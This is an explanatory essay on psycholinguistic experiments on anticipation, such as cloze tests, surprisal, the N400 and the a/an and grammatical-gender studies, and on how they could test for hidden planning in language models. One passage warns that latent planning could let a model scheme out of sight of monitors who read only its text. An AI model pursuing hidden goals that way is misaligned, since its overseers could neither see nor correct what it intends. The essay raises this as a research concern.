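# Using Psycholinguistic Tests of Anticipation to Detect Planning Ahead in Language Models

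## What anticipation means for people and for language models

Most English speakers reading "You never forget how to ride a" expect the next word to be "bicycle". They read "bicycle" faster than they would read "elephant" there, and their brains respond to it less strongly. Psycholinguists, who study how people understand and produce language, have two explanations. Readers may think of the word before they see it, or they may fit it into the sentence with almost no effort once they do. Reading times at the last word would look the same in both cases.

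Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise a similar question about writing. A model that ends a paragraph well may have planned the ending from the first line or found it only at the last moment, and the finished text does not show which. Psycholinguists have spent about forty years on experiments that distinguish between these two explanations in people. Some of those experiments now have counterparts for language models.

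### How psycholinguists measure expectation

Huettig, Audring and Jackendoff define prediction as pre-activation, in which some part of a word (its meaning, grammar or form) becomes active in the mind before the word's letters or sounds could have triggered it. A reader can therefore predict something about a word without predicting the word itself. In "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly a kite", an example from Wong, Reichle and Veldre's *Prediction in reading* (2024), few people would guess "fly" in advance, though nearly everyone could expect a verb there.

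Integration means fitting a word into the meaning of the sentence after it has appeared. People find "bridge" easier to process after "The boy swam under the" than after "The boy slept under the". But as Kamide (2008) points out in *Anticipatory Processes in Sentence Processing*, even readers who did not anticipate the word would find it easier to integrate after "swam". The same objection weakens a number of earlier studies, which drew conclusions about anticipation from how fast people processed the target word itself.

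To measure how predictable a word is, researchers show people the start of a sentence and ask for the first continuation that comes to mind. The share of people who produce a given word is its cloze probability. If 36 people out of 40 write "bicycle", its cloze probability is 0.9. In one large collection of such answers, which covers 3,085 sentences, the most common endings for "He hated bees and feared encountering a" are "hive", "swarm", "bee" and "nest". The method is impractical for unlikely words. Oh and Linzen, in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, note that hardly anyone would complete "I purchased a" with "cassowary", so estimating the probability of such words would take millions of participants.

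Surprisal gets round this by taking the probability from a statistical model of language. It is the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it:

surprisal(word) = −log p(word | context)

In base 2, a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. The linguists John Hale (2001) and Roger Levy (2008) laid the foundations of surprisal theory, which holds that the effort of processing a word grows in proportion to its surprisal.

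Researchers now mostly take the probabilities from language models, but a model's expectations only loosely match a reader's. *Surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) compared three small models with the cloze answers for those 3,085 sentences, and the best correlation was 0.45. Larger models do not help. According to Oh and Linzen, since about 2022 models that predict text better have matched human reading times worse, because they now guess the next word far better than people can.

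Surprisal cannot settle the dispute over "bicycle" either, because nobody can compute it until the word is known. *Generalized Measures of Anticipation and Responsivity in Online Language Processing* (2024) formally defines a measure as responsive if its value depends on which word comes next, and anticipatory if it does not. Surprisal is responsive, while entropy, the average surprisal over all the words that might come next, is anticipatory because the context alone determines it.

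The N400 is a brain potential that electrodes on the scalp pick up about 200 to 500 milliseconds after a word, and it is smaller when the word is expected. Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard discovered it with sentences such as "He spread the warm bread with socks", where "socks" produced a larger response than "butter". They later showed that even among sensible endings, the N400 is smaller when cloze probability is higher. The N400 therefore looks like a trace of prediction, although it arises after the word is on the screen, and by 400 milliseconds a person reading normally has usually moved on to the next word. Wong and colleagues describe a continuing debate over whether the N400 reflects the retrieval of a word's meaning or a later stage, such as integration.

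### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, p(next token | all tokens so far). After "You never forget how to ride a", most of the probability might go to "bicycle" and some to "bike" or "horse". A simple procedure then picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by probability, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This procedure doesn't require the model to draft the ending in advance.

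The model passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token position has a hidden state, a vector of numbers that later layers build on. These hidden states can be pictured as a grid, with the words of the sentence along the bottom and the layers rising above them. A mechanism called attention lets each position use hidden states from earlier positions but not later ones. So if the hidden states above "forget" contain information about "bicycle", the model must have derived it from "You never forget" and any earlier text.

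Researchers have several ways of looking into the grid:

- A probe is a small classifier that learns to read some property from hidden states, for example which word will come five tokens later.
- Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from a run on a different text, to see whether the output changes.
- Steering adds a chosen direction to the hidden states, to push the model's output towards a concept.
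- Sparse features come from a second network (a transcoder is one kind) that learns to re-describe the model's activity as a large set of components. Most are zero at any moment, and each ideally responds to one recognisable concept, such as accountants. Researchers can switch a feature off and watch what the model writes instead.

Probes are easy to run, but their results are also easy to over-interpret. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, imagine a model that only prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, even though the task needs no planning. A probe can also succeed by inferring the answer from other information. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, used a model's hidden states to try to identify the path it had not taken in small symbolic puzzles, and found that identifying the chosen option could reveal the other by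 elimination. On matched puzzles that removed this shortcut, accuracy fell to 52.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. Sion concludes only that this probe failed to find a representation of the other path, not that the model had none.

### Next-token prediction and lookahead

Researchers dispute whether "bicycle" becomes active in people's minds before it appears. A language model always computes a probability for "bicycle" after "ride a", because it is built to predict the next word, so a high probability there is not evidence of foresight in any interesting sense. The open question is whether the model uses information about "bicycle" earlier, while choosing the word after "forget". Using information about later tokens to choose the current one is called lookahead.

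Training scores each position only on the next token, so it is not obvious why a model would learn to anticipate later ones. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two ways hidden states could still come to hold information that helps later. In pre-caching, the model computes information that is useless for the next token but useful for later ones. Training can encourage this because later positions draw on earlier hidden states, so training to reduce error at a later position also adjusts the computation that produced those states. Breadcrumbs are information the model computes for the next token that happens to help with later tokens too.

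To distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues used "myopic training", which blocks the training signal from later errors to earlier positions. This method does not reward pre-caching, but the model can still leave breadcrumbs. They first tested it on an artificial task in which each answer was a sum of values that the model could best work out at ten earlier positions. The ordinary model's error on this task was close to zero, while the myopic model did no better than one that always answers zero.

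The results were different on ordinary text, where models were scored by the average surprisal of the actual next token (lower is better). GPT-2, a small model, scored 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not draw on earlier positions at all scored 5.33. Most of the benefit of context therefore remained without pre-caching, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. Pre-caching increased with model size, but the largest model in the study had 2.8 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems.

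*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) complicates this. It found a much wider gap, 2.53 against 3.29, in very small models trained on children's stories. The models needed pre-caching to predict the stories well, but not for simple grammar. The paper also tested which features of Gemma 2, a larger model from Google, help a probe guess tokens up to five places further on. Features that mainly influenced later tokens contributed less to those guesses than features that served the next token. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It also means that a probe's success at predicting future words is a poor measure of how much a model prepares for them.

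How far ahead such information reaches depends on the text. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found that, on general text, probes became less accurate with each extra token of distance, and at eight tokens did no better than guesses from word frequency alone. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports a similarly short reach for models trained on an artificial grammar, where local rules mostly determine what comes next. Models trained to find paths carried comparatively more information about later steps before they produced the first one. A fair test of lookahead therefore needs text whose ending constrains what comes before it, which is why so much of the research uses rhymes and the choice between "a" and "an".

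### Hidden plans and written-out plans

Lookahead can be as slight as a vague expectation of the topic. Hanna and Ameisen define a plan more narrowly, as a representation of a later word or concept that causes the model to produce it and also shapes the words in between so that it fits. The alternative is improvisation, in which the model writes token by token and chooses the ending only when it reaches it. For example, both kinds of model could write that people never forget how to ride a bicycle. An improvising model might write "ride" because riding is something people never forget, and reach "bicycle" only after "a". A planning model would represent "bicycle" from early in the sentence and write "ride" partly because of it.

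Sion compares the problem to watching someone turn left at a junction. The driver may have weighed two routes, followed a habit or applied a simple rule, and the turn would look the same in each case. Three claims about a model therefore need separate evidence: that its hidden states contain information about a possible future, that it built this information by working through possibilities, and that the information guided its choice.

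Many models also plan in writing. In chain of thought, the model writes its intermediate steps as ordinary text before it answers. People can read this text, and the model uses it as context. If the text includes "end on bicycle", the model can copy the word later, so its success is not evidence of what its hidden states held beforehand. Other designs add computation without producing readable text. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) lists pause tokens, which give the model extra steps before it answers, and models that run the same block of layers repeatedly. Ma and Rui reserve the term "latent planning" for plans that exist only in hidden states, and an experiment on those plans has to exclude written reasoning.

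The distinction matters for judging goals and deception because people who monitor a model often see only its text, and Hanna and Ameisen warn that hidden planning could let a model scheme without alerting them. Keeping a rhyme word ready for later is far from having a goal, but a model that could not choose its words to bring about a later outcome would have little means of pursuing a hidden goal.

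### A reader and a writer at once

In a typical experiment on prediction, participants hear or read sentences that someone else wrote, and the experimenter can end a sentence with "elephant" where participants expect "bicycle". When a language model writes, it produces the last word itself, so there is no word chosen by someone else that could be easy or hard to process.

Researchers can put the model in the listener's position by giving it a fixed text and recording its surprisal at "bicycle". That surprisal is the model's output probability for the word on a different scale, so it adds no information beyond the model's next-token prediction. In studies of people, a relation between cloze probability and the N400 is an empirical finding, because cloze probability comes from one group's guesses and the N400 from another group's brain responses.

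By design, the model also uses the same machinery to predict other writers' text and to produce its own. A hidden state that carries "bicycle" could be an expectation about how another writer's sentence will end or a step towards writing that ending, and the model need not process the two differently. *Prediction and Production of Simple Mathematical Equations* describes an influential account of human language, by Gary Dell and Franklin Chang, that treats predicting the next word as akin to planning to say it. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) leaves open how far the two processes are separate in the mind.

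In one respect, models are easier to test than people. Listeners can use later words to work out one they missed. *Uses of Linguistic Context in Speech Listening* gives the example of someone who hears "My friend gave me an adorable …, that loves chasing squirrels" and works out afterwards that the lost word was "puppy". An experimenter who asks only at the end cannot tell whether the listener anticipated the word or worked it out later. In a sentence that begins "You never forget how to", a model's hidden state at "forget" is complete before any later word exists, and later words cannot change it. Researchers can stop the model there, change one part of the state, and run the rest of the sentence with and without the change. They still have to account for the context, because "You never forget how to" may suggest "bicycle" clearly enough for a probe to predict the ending even if the model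 has prepared nothing.

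## Separating prediction from integration with plausibility and frequency controls

Psycholinguists have the same problem with context. After "You never forget how to ride a", readers can guess "bicycle", but "bicycle" is also a far more plausible ending than "elephant", and it often occurs near "ride". Any of these three properties could make the N400 smaller. To tell which one does, researchers measure each property separately and hold the others constant, either by choosing sentences that match on them or by controlling for them statistically.

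### Three accounts of the N400

On the prediction account, the N400 reflects how much of a word's meaning the brain still has to activate when the word appears. A helpful context activates some of that meaning in advance. Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2024) review the evidence for this view in *Strong Prediction*. A word on its own produces a large N400, which shrinks as the context becomes more supportive. Unlikely words produce about the same N400 whether readers expected a different word, as in "The bill was due at the end of the hour" (most people expect "month"), or no word in particular, as in "He kicked himself when he realized that he forgot the key". The N400 therefore seems to depend on how well the context prepared readers for the word they saw, not on whether they had expected a different one.

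Supporters disagree about how definite this preparation is. Some think readers settle on a single word and need extra processing if they are wrong. Others think the context partly activates many words at once, with no extra processing when an unexpected word appears. Wong and colleagues see growing support for this second, graded view. Eye-movement studies have found little slowing after wrong guesses, and an unexpected word is easier to read if its meaning is close to the expected one.

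Peter Hagoort and Jos van Berkum have defended the integration account, in which the N400 reflects the effort of integrating a word using both the sentence and general knowledge. On this account, "elephant" takes more work to integrate than "bicycle" because people seldom ride elephants.

Hybrid accounts include both processes, prediction and then integration. Baggio and Hagoort proposed in 2011 that the brain retrieves a word's meaning from long-term memory while the N400 is rising, and combines it with the context from the peak onwards. *A Theoretical Framework for a Hybrid View of the N400* links the predictive part to a comparison between the semantic features the context activated and those the word has. If a hybrid account is right, a word's predictability should affect the brain's response earlier than its plausibility does.

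*Retrieval (N400) and integration (P600) in expectation-based comprehension* (Aurnhammer, Delogu and colleagues, 2021) instead attributes the N400 to retrieval alone and integration to the P600, a positive potential that begins about 600 milliseconds after a word.

### Why predictable words have other advantages

A word that many people offer as a completion is nearly always sensible, because few people finish sentences with nonsense, but people rarely offer some sensible words. Michaelov and colleagues ended sentences such as "On his vacation, he got some much needed" with "rest", "relaxation", "sun" or "airlines". The most popular endings had an average cloze probability of 49.8%, and endings like "relaxation" and "sun" only 2.3%. Yet on a scale from 1 (very plausible) to 5 (very implausible), raters gave the popular endings 1.4, endings like "relaxation" and "sun" 1.5, and endings like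 "airlines" 4.3. Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation* that absurd words and sensible but rare ones both typically have a cloze probability of zero.

Predictable words also tend to be related to other words in the sentence. In Kutas and Hillyard's "He spread the warm bread with socks", the word "socks" makes no sense, but it is also unrelated to "spread" and "bread", whereas "butter" is related to both. Aurnhammer and colleagues argue that this well-known contrast cannot separate the effect of readers' expectations from the effect of associations between words.

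Common words fit into more sentences and come to mind more easily, so people offer them more often in a cloze test. They also generally produce a smaller N400. Researchers also count a word's neighbours, the words that differ from it by one letter (as "cot" differs from "cat"), because the number affects the N400. Trott, Michaelov and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*, warn that researchers who ignore such properties can report a false effect or miss a real one.

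One remedy is to build sentences in which the properties vary independently. Aurnhammer and colleagues wrote German sentences in which a lumberjack either sharpened or ate an axe, after a clause about either stacking wood or watching a film. The clause changed how many related words preceded "axe" without making "axe" more or less expected. In 40 readers, the N400 varied with both the related words and whether "axe" was expected, while the P600 varied only with expectation. The researchers acknowledge that the control was incomplete because "sharpened" is more closely related to "axe" than "ate" is.

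Other studies compared only unpredictable words, some sensible and some absurd. They could show that plausibility affects the N400 when words are unpredictable, but not how much it contributes to the N400's steady decrease as words become more predictable.

### Predictability and plausibility in 334 readers

*Dissociable effects of prediction and integration during language comprehension* (Nieuwland, Barr and colleagues, 2020) examined the whole scale. It reanalysed recordings from an experiment on "a" and "an" run in nine laboratories for *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension* (Nieuwland, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, 2018). The 334 readers saw 80 sentences, each with either an expected noun, such as "bicycle", or an unexpected one, such as "elephant".

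Two further groups of volunteers provided the measures. For predictability, 30 people per list completed each sentence from the article onwards. For plausibility, 31 people per list read each sentence up to and including the noun and rated the event it described from 1 (very implausible) to 7 (very plausible). The two measures had a correlation of 0.73, high enough to make them hard to separate, but their relation was far from linear, which helped. Predictable nouns were nearly all plausible, with an average rating of 5.9 and little spread, while unpredictable nouns averaged 3.8 and varied widely. Most of the information about plausibility separate from predictability must therefore have come from the unpredictable nouns.

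The researchers also scored how closely each noun was related to the other words in its sentence, using a measure that treats words as similar if they occur in similar texts. They then fitted this regression:

voltage ~ predictability + plausibility + similarity + frequency + neighbourhood + laboratory

The regression estimates how much scalp voltage changes when one property increases and the others stay the same. Further terms, omitted here, allowed these effects to differ between readers and between sentences. Most earlier studies averaged the signal over a few hundred milliseconds. Nieuwland and colleagues instead repeated the regression for every 4-millisecond sample at each of 22 electrodes, about 6,000 regressions in total, and corrected for the number of tests.

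The effect of predictability began about 200 milliseconds after the noun appeared and peaked at around 330. Plausibility had a smaller effect, which lasted from about 350 to 650 milliseconds and was strongest over the right side of the head. Similarity had no reliable effect once the other properties were in the regression, and measuring it a second way led to the same conclusions about predictability and plausibility. When the researchers allowed the effect of each property to depend on the others, the plausibility effect became much weaker but was still detectable just after the peak.

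Hybrid accounts predict this order, which is harder to explain if the whole N400 reflects one process. Aurnhammer and colleagues, who assign integration to the P600, would have to attribute the plausibility effect to easier retrieval. However, the analysis was not pre-registered. All the sentences also strongly suggested one particular noun, and Nieuwland and colleagues expect integration to contribute more when the context doesn't suggest a particular word.

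The researchers also caution that cloze probability may partly reflect integration, and that plausibility ratings may partly reflect how active a meaning already was. Both could even be noisy measures of a single process, although they consider this unlikely because the two effects followed such different time courses. *Understanding words in context*, a study of children's brain responses, defends the usual reading of cloze as a measure of prediction on the grounds that the test records which word people produce, not how well an unexpected word would have fitted. But the words people produce may still be the easiest to integrate.

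Even the effect at 200 milliseconds is a response to a word already in view, a limitation that no regression on these recordings can remove.

### Whether surprisal can replace plausibility

Michaelov and colleagues thought the plausibility effect might actually be an effect of predictability. If cloze probability cannot distinguish an unlikely word from an extremely unlikely one, plausibility ratings could be capturing that difference. The researchers tested this with 50 readers, 125 sentence openings and the four kinds of ending described above, using surprisal from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a finer measure of predictability.

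Plausibility ratings improved a regression that contained cloze probability and similarity, as Nieuwland and colleagues would expect, but did not reliably improve one that contained GPT-3's surprisal. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that prediction alone may account for both effects.

The statistics support a weaker conclusion. GPT-3's surprisal had a correlation of 0.85 with the plausibility ratings but only −0.33 with cloze probability, so it may have made the ratings redundant because it largely measures plausibility itself. The fact that GPT-3 predicts words does not show that the readers were predicting them. Michaelov and colleagues also averaged the signal from 300 to 500 milliseconds. They leave open whether their result would hold in a moment-by-moment analysis, which is how Nieuwland and colleagues distinguished the effects of predictability and plausibility.

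Surprisal does not always account for the effects of plausibility. Trott and colleagues describe an experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen with sentences such as "When the rock fell on the vase, it broke". GPT-3's probabilities explained some of people's choices about what "it" referred to, but ratings of which reading was more plausible explained much more. Krieger and colleagues tested surprisal against brain responses from three German experiments and found that it did not consistently account for either the N400 or the P600. Words merely associated with the context distorted surprisal, particularly in smaller models.

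Researchers can measure predictability with one group of people and plausibility with another. A language model's next-token probability combines the two, so a similar regression would not separate prediction from integration in the model's output.

### The same controls for generated text

Suppose a model writes a mystery that opens with muddy footprints and ends by revealing that the gardener is the thief. The model may have included the footprints because it already planned to make the gardener the thief, or it may have written them as scenery and chosen the gardener later because he fit them. Readers would admire the foreshadowing and find the story equally coherent either way. Their judgement is a kind of plausibility rating, which measures how well the ending fits what came before, and a model that improvises can achieve a good fit by choosing the ending last.

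To run something like a cloze test on a language model, we can stop the story after the footprints and have the model finish it a hundred times. If the gardener is guilty in 90 of the endings, that outcome has something like a cloze probability of 0.9 at that point. This would not show that the model had already represented the gardener as the culprit when the story stopped, because each new sentence could have made the gardener a little more likely until no other ending made sense. A wide spread of culprits would be more informative, because all the continuations start from the same hidden states, and a firm plan in those states should have produced more agreement.

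To control for plausibility, researchers could choose openings that people who have read nothing further judge to suit two endings equally well. If researchers could still predict from the hidden states at the footprints which culprit the model usually chose, plausibility could not explain the result. This would show that the information was present early, but not that the model used it.

A model may produce a word just because it is common, and a probe may seem to detect a future word for the same reason. "The" makes up roughly one word in twenty of English text, so a probe that always guesses "the" will be right about 5% of the time without using the hidden states. The problem is worse with only two possible answers, since a probe for "a" or "an" can score well by always choosing "a". The appropriate check is to compare the probe with guesses based on word frequency, as Ma and Rui do. Researchers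 can also test words of similar frequency against each other.

Relatedness is harder to remove, since a probe can predict "bicycle" from a paragraph about pedals and helmets even if the language model has not prepared the word. For experiments on people, Trott and colleagues recommend comparing a statistical model that includes the variable of interest with one that leaves it out. Both models should include a measure of how predictable the wording is. A similar comparison would help with probes. Researchers would first predict the later word from its frequency, its similarity to the context and the predictions of a separate system given only the text. Adding the hidden states should then improve the prediction. If it does not, the probe has found only information that was already available from the text.

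### Early puzzles for GPT-3 and GPT-4

Some early informal tests of foresight in GPT-3 and GPT-4 relied entirely on the text the models produced, and they show how little can be learned about planning from output alone.

GPT-3 wrote a poem about an angry turtle in which one line ended in "true" and the next read "If you take the time, he'll be friends with you". GPT-3 could have written the second line without planning its ending, even though few words that rhyme with "true" could follow "with" and the line addresses the reader from its second word. Lines that follow "true" in a poem often end in "you", so they often contain words that lead up to it. A model that has learned this pattern can write "If you" because such openings are common there, and each further word makes "you" a more likely ending. Elsewhere in the poem, "shell" suits a turtle, while the line ending in "tell" changes the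 topic from the turtle's anger to its inability to explain itself. That suggests GPT-3 chose "shell" for the subject and "tell" for the rhyme, but it doesn't show whether GPT-3 settled on "tell" at the start of the second line or at the end. Finding out requires intervening on the hidden states, which researchers later did with rhyming couplets.

Failures are also hard to interpret. GPT-4 reliably failed to rearrange "broke he saw the" into "he broke the saw". It tended to use "saw" as a verb, which left no good place for "broke". Looking ahead should have revealed the problem, but "saw" is far more common as a verb than as a noun, so frequency may have outweighed whatever lookahead GPT-4 had. Failing on one awkward sentence doesn't show that a model never looks ahead on ordinary ones.

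A small arithmetic puzzle appears to be a stricter test. It defines three functions, f(y) = y × y, g(y) = y + 2 and h(y) = y × 3, sets x to 4, and asks for a combination that equals 50. The answer is g(h(f(x))), since 4 squared is 16, three times 16 is 48, and 48 plus 2 is 50. The calculation starts with f, but the written answer starts with g, so the model has to choose the last step of the calculation first. GPT-4 answered f(g(h(x))), which equals 196, though it calculated that value correctly when asked. Once it had written f first, it could no longer reach 50, because any expression with f on the outside equals a square number and 50 is not a square.

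GPT-4 may have written "f" with nothing in mind, or it may have had its whole wrong answer in mind from the start. A correct answer would also have been ambiguous, because a model could find it one letter at a time without ever representing the complete expression. Only g can come first, since 50 is neither a square nor a multiple of three. That leaves 48, which is a multiple of three but not a square, so h comes next.

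GPT-4 solved such puzzles when told to try several combinations in writing before answering. Today's leading models easily solve puzzles of this size, but they routinely reason in writing first, so their success is not evidence of a hidden plan. A fairer version would require an immediate answer and use a target number that leaves all three functions possible at the first step.

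## Measuring before the predicted word arrives

To rule out integration, psycholinguists can measure readers' responses one word before "bicycle" appears. English articles are convenient for this because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word, which the reader has not seen yet. "Bicycle" can follow "You never forget how to ride a" but not "You never forget how to ride an". If readers respond differently to the two articles, they may already have "bicycle" in mind.

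### The a/an experiment

Katherine DeLong, Thomas Urbach and Marta Kutas ran the best-known version of this test in *Probabilistic word pre-activation during language comprehension inferred from electrical brain activity* (2005). Thirty-two people read 80 sentences such as "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly", which continued with either "a kite" or "an airplane". In a cloze test, 86% of people continued that fragment with "a", and 89% of those who saw it with "a" added wrote "kite".

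"A" and "an" mean the same thing and are both grammatical after "fly". The choice between them depends only on the opening sound of the next word, so a reader with no expectation about that word should find "an" no harder to integrate into the sentence than "a". If "an" produces a larger N400, the reader must have expected a word that starts with a consonant, most likely "kite". The greater frequency of "a" cannot explain the difference, because other sentences led readers to expect a noun that starts with a vowel.

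DeLong and colleagues found that the N400 at the article became smaller as the article's cloze probability rose. They concluded that readers anticipate likely words, including their opening sounds, and do so more strongly for more probable words. By 2018 other publications had cited the paper 766 times, and several reviews treated it as decisive.

The statistics were weaker than that reputation suggests. The researchers sorted 2,560 measurements into ten bands by cloze probability, averaged each band and correlated the ten averages with predictability. The least predictable band contained 37.5% of the data and the most predictable about 4%, but both counted equally in the correlation. At an electrode on the top of the head, the correlation was 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.92, so the true relation could have been anywhere from almost absent to nearly perfect. According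 to Nieuwland and colleagues, DeLong's doctoral thesis also reported a direct comparison of predictable and unpredictable articles that found no significant difference, and the published paper left this result out.

### Nine laboratories repeat it

Nieuwland and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same sentences and 334 readers. They pre-registered two analyses, publishing the plans in advance so that they could not choose a method to suit the results. One repeated the original correlation of ten averages, and the other was a regression on the individual measurements that allowed for differences between readers and between sentences. The later reanalysis of plausibility used these readers' recordings.

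The regression reproduced the effect at the noun. The voltage changed by 2.22 microvolts (confidence interval 1.76 to 2.69) between a noun that nobody expected and one that everybody expected. At the article, the change was 0.29 microvolts (−0.08 to 0.67), so the data did not rule out zero. In the correlation analysis, no laboratory found the predicted article effect at the electrodes where DeLong and colleagues had reported it, and two found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

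To check whether these readers paid attention to articles, the researchers also showed them sentences with the wrong article, such as "David found a apple". The noun after the wrong article produced a P600 in every laboratory, so the readers knew the rule and noticed when a sentence broke it.

Even the 0.29 microvolts may be partly noise. The two versions of each sentence were identical up to the article, so a voltage difference before it could not be a response to "a" or "an". Yet the same regression gave 0.16 microvolts for the period just before the article. When the researchers corrected for a longer stretch of earlier voltage, the estimate at the article fell to 0.14 microvolts. Their unplanned Bayesian analyses favoured a very small positive effect over either no effect or one of the original size, which they estimated at roughly 1.25 microvolts.

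The replication therefore does not rule out that readers anticipate a word's first sound. If they do, the effect at the article is too small for an experiment with the usual 30 or so participants to detect reliably.

### Replies and pooled data

In *An exploratory data analysis of word form prediction during word-by-word reading*, Urbach, DeLong and colleagues (2020) responded by combining the 2005 data with data from two later experiments in the same laboratory, for a total of 88 readers and about 12,000 measurements. They fitted regressions with and without the article's cloze probability, every 8 milliseconds at each of 26 electrodes, and compared the two using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra terms.

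Cloze probability made no difference to the fit before the article appeared. From about 300 to 500 milliseconds afterwards, it clearly improved the fit, mostly towards the back of the head, and the voltage changed in the direction that DeLong and colleagues had reported. At the electrode with the largest effect, the estimated difference between a completely unexpected article and a completely expected one was roughly 0.8 microvolts. This is probably too high, because picking the largest effect from 26 electrodes tends to inflate the estimate.

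The 2005 experiment alone gave no clear evidence under this method. The support came mainly from the two later experiments, each with more than twice as many measurements. Urbach and colleagues call their analysis exploratory because they already knew the results of earlier analyses of the data. They agree with their critics that the effect, if it exists, is relatively small.

Independent data give a similar result. In *Are words pre-activated probabilistically during sentence comprehension?*, Nicenboim, Vasishth and Roesler (2020) tested 120 readers of German, in which articles can show a noun's grammatical gender. Their own results were inconclusive. After combining them with public data from recent replication attempts, including the nine-laboratory study, they found what they call a relatively clear but very small effect. Because the pooled studies used different cues, this is better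 evidence for anticipation in general than for the specific claim that readers anticipate a word's opening sound.

### "An old kite"

The a/an argument has a weakness that more data cannot fix. The choice of article depends on the next word, which need not be the noun, so "The boy went out to fly an" can still continue with "old kite." Nieuwland and colleagues found that a noun directly follows "a" or "an" only 33% of the time in large collections of American and British English. Readers who expect "kite" could reasonably still expect it after "an," only a word later.

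This makes a missing effect hard to interpret. Reviewers of the paper by Nieuwland and colleagues pointed out that a reader who expects a certain meaning must still settle on a particular word for it, retrieve the word's sound and assume that it will come next before expecting "a" or "an". Someone who expects the boy to fly some kind of aircraft might have "a plane" or "an aeroplane" in mind. A reader could therefore anticipate the noun's meaning with confidence and still show no response to the article. The reviewers also questioned why the response should be an N400, which researchers usually connect with meaning, when "a" and "an" mean the same thing.

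A positive result is less vulnerable to the objection that "kite" could still follow "an", as in "an old kite". If readers respond to "an" because they expected "kite", that possibility means only that they expected "kite" to come right after the article.

The experiment made such an expectation unusually reasonable, because a noun directly followed every critical article and the words appeared one at a time, two per second, which is slower than normal reading. People reading ordinary text often do not look at articles. In the eye-tracking study *Spanish Readers Skip Articles Regardless of Gender and Number Agreement*, readers skipped 63% to 68% of singular articles but only about 10% of the nouns after them. They skipped articles at similar rates whether or not the article they could glimpse ahead agreed with the noun. Even a reliable article effect in the laboratory might therefore reveal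 little about everyday reading.

### Grammatical gender

Grammatical gender avoids the problem of "an old kite", where the adjective changes the article. In Spanish, "a basket" is *una canasta* (feminine) and "a sack" is *un costal* (masculine). The article must agree with its noun even when adjectives come between them, so *un* rules out *canasta*. The rest of the argument still holds, because *un* and *una* mean the same thing and both are grammatical until the noun appears.

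Wicha, Moreno and Kutas applied this method in *Anticipating words and their gender* (2004). Spanish speakers read sentences such as "Little Red Riding Hood carried the food for her grandmother in a ...", where the gender of the article "a" either matched the expected noun, "basket", or did not. Articles of the wrong gender produced a more positive voltage about 500 to 700 milliseconds later. The same group had found a larger N400 instead in an earlier experiment, in which people listened to the sentences and saw a drawing in place of the noun.

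In Dutch, gender can also appear on adjectives. In *Anticipating Upcoming Words in Discourse* (2005), Van Berkum, Brown and colleagues played people short stories, including one about a burglar who easily finds a family's safe. In a separate test, 83% of people given the story up to the point where the safe "was situated behind a" continued with the Dutch word for "painting". That word is neuter, so "big" before it is *groot*, whereas before "bookcase", which has common gender, it is *grote*. Listeners heard either a *groot* but unobtrusive painting or a *grote* but unobtrusive bookcase. The words "but unobtrusive" separated the response to the adjective from the response to the noun.

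Gender is a more specific clue than meaning to what a listener expects. Van Berkum and colleagues note that a Dutch noun's gender cannot be worked out from its meaning or form, so speakers have to memorise it. A listener who expected only "some large object on a wall" would therefore not expect any particular gender. A response to an ending of the wrong gender suggests that the listener had a particular noun in mind.

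The 24 listeners showed a small positive deflection between 50 and 250 milliseconds after the start of an ending that did not fit the expected noun. The deflection disappeared when people heard the final sentences without the stories. In a separate experiment, readers who pressed a key for each new word slowed down after an unexpected ending, before they reached the noun.

Van Berkum and colleagues looked at the averaged recordings before choosing the period from 50 to 250 milliseconds, which makes it easier to mistake a chance bump for an effect. Fleur, Flecken and colleagues report in *Definitely saw it coming?* that a large pre-registered study later failed to reproduce the deflection, and that the follow-up studies in Dutch disagreed. One found a negative deflection at the front right of the head from 300 to 600 milliseconds, another found one from 900 to 1,200 milliseconds, and a third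 found no significant effect. Experiments in Spanish and Italian have more often found something like an N400. If a deflection in either direction at almost any time counts as support, the hypothesis is very hard to refute.

### Expecting an article or revising a noun

Suppose a Dutch reader expects *de kerk* ("the church") but sees *het*, the article for neuter nouns. The reader may have expected the word *de* and noticed its absence, or may have expected only the noun and used *het* to rule out "church" and look for another noun. Either process would produce a response at the article.

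Fleur and colleagues separated the two explanations using a third Dutch article, *een* ("a"), which is the same for both genders. They wrote two versions of each story. In one, a religious family sets out on Sunday morning, as always, and readers are meant to expect "the church". In the other, a religious mother always looks for a place to worship on holiday, and readers are meant to expect "a church". Both versions then continued with either *de kerk* ("the church") or *het gebedshuis* ("the house of worship"). Readers who expected *een* had no reason to expect *de* rather than *het*, so a response caused by a mismatch with an expected article should appear only in the first version, while a response caused by revising the noun should appear in both.

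The first experiment, with 48 readers, found a response to the wrong gender but could not determine its cause. The second, with 80 readers, found evidence for both explanations. From 300 to 400 milliseconds, the wrong gender changed the voltage at the back of the head by 0.78 microvolts when readers expected "the", but by only 0.05 when they expected "a". From 500 to 700 milliseconds, the change over a wider area was similar in both versions, at 0.62 and 0.50 microvolts.

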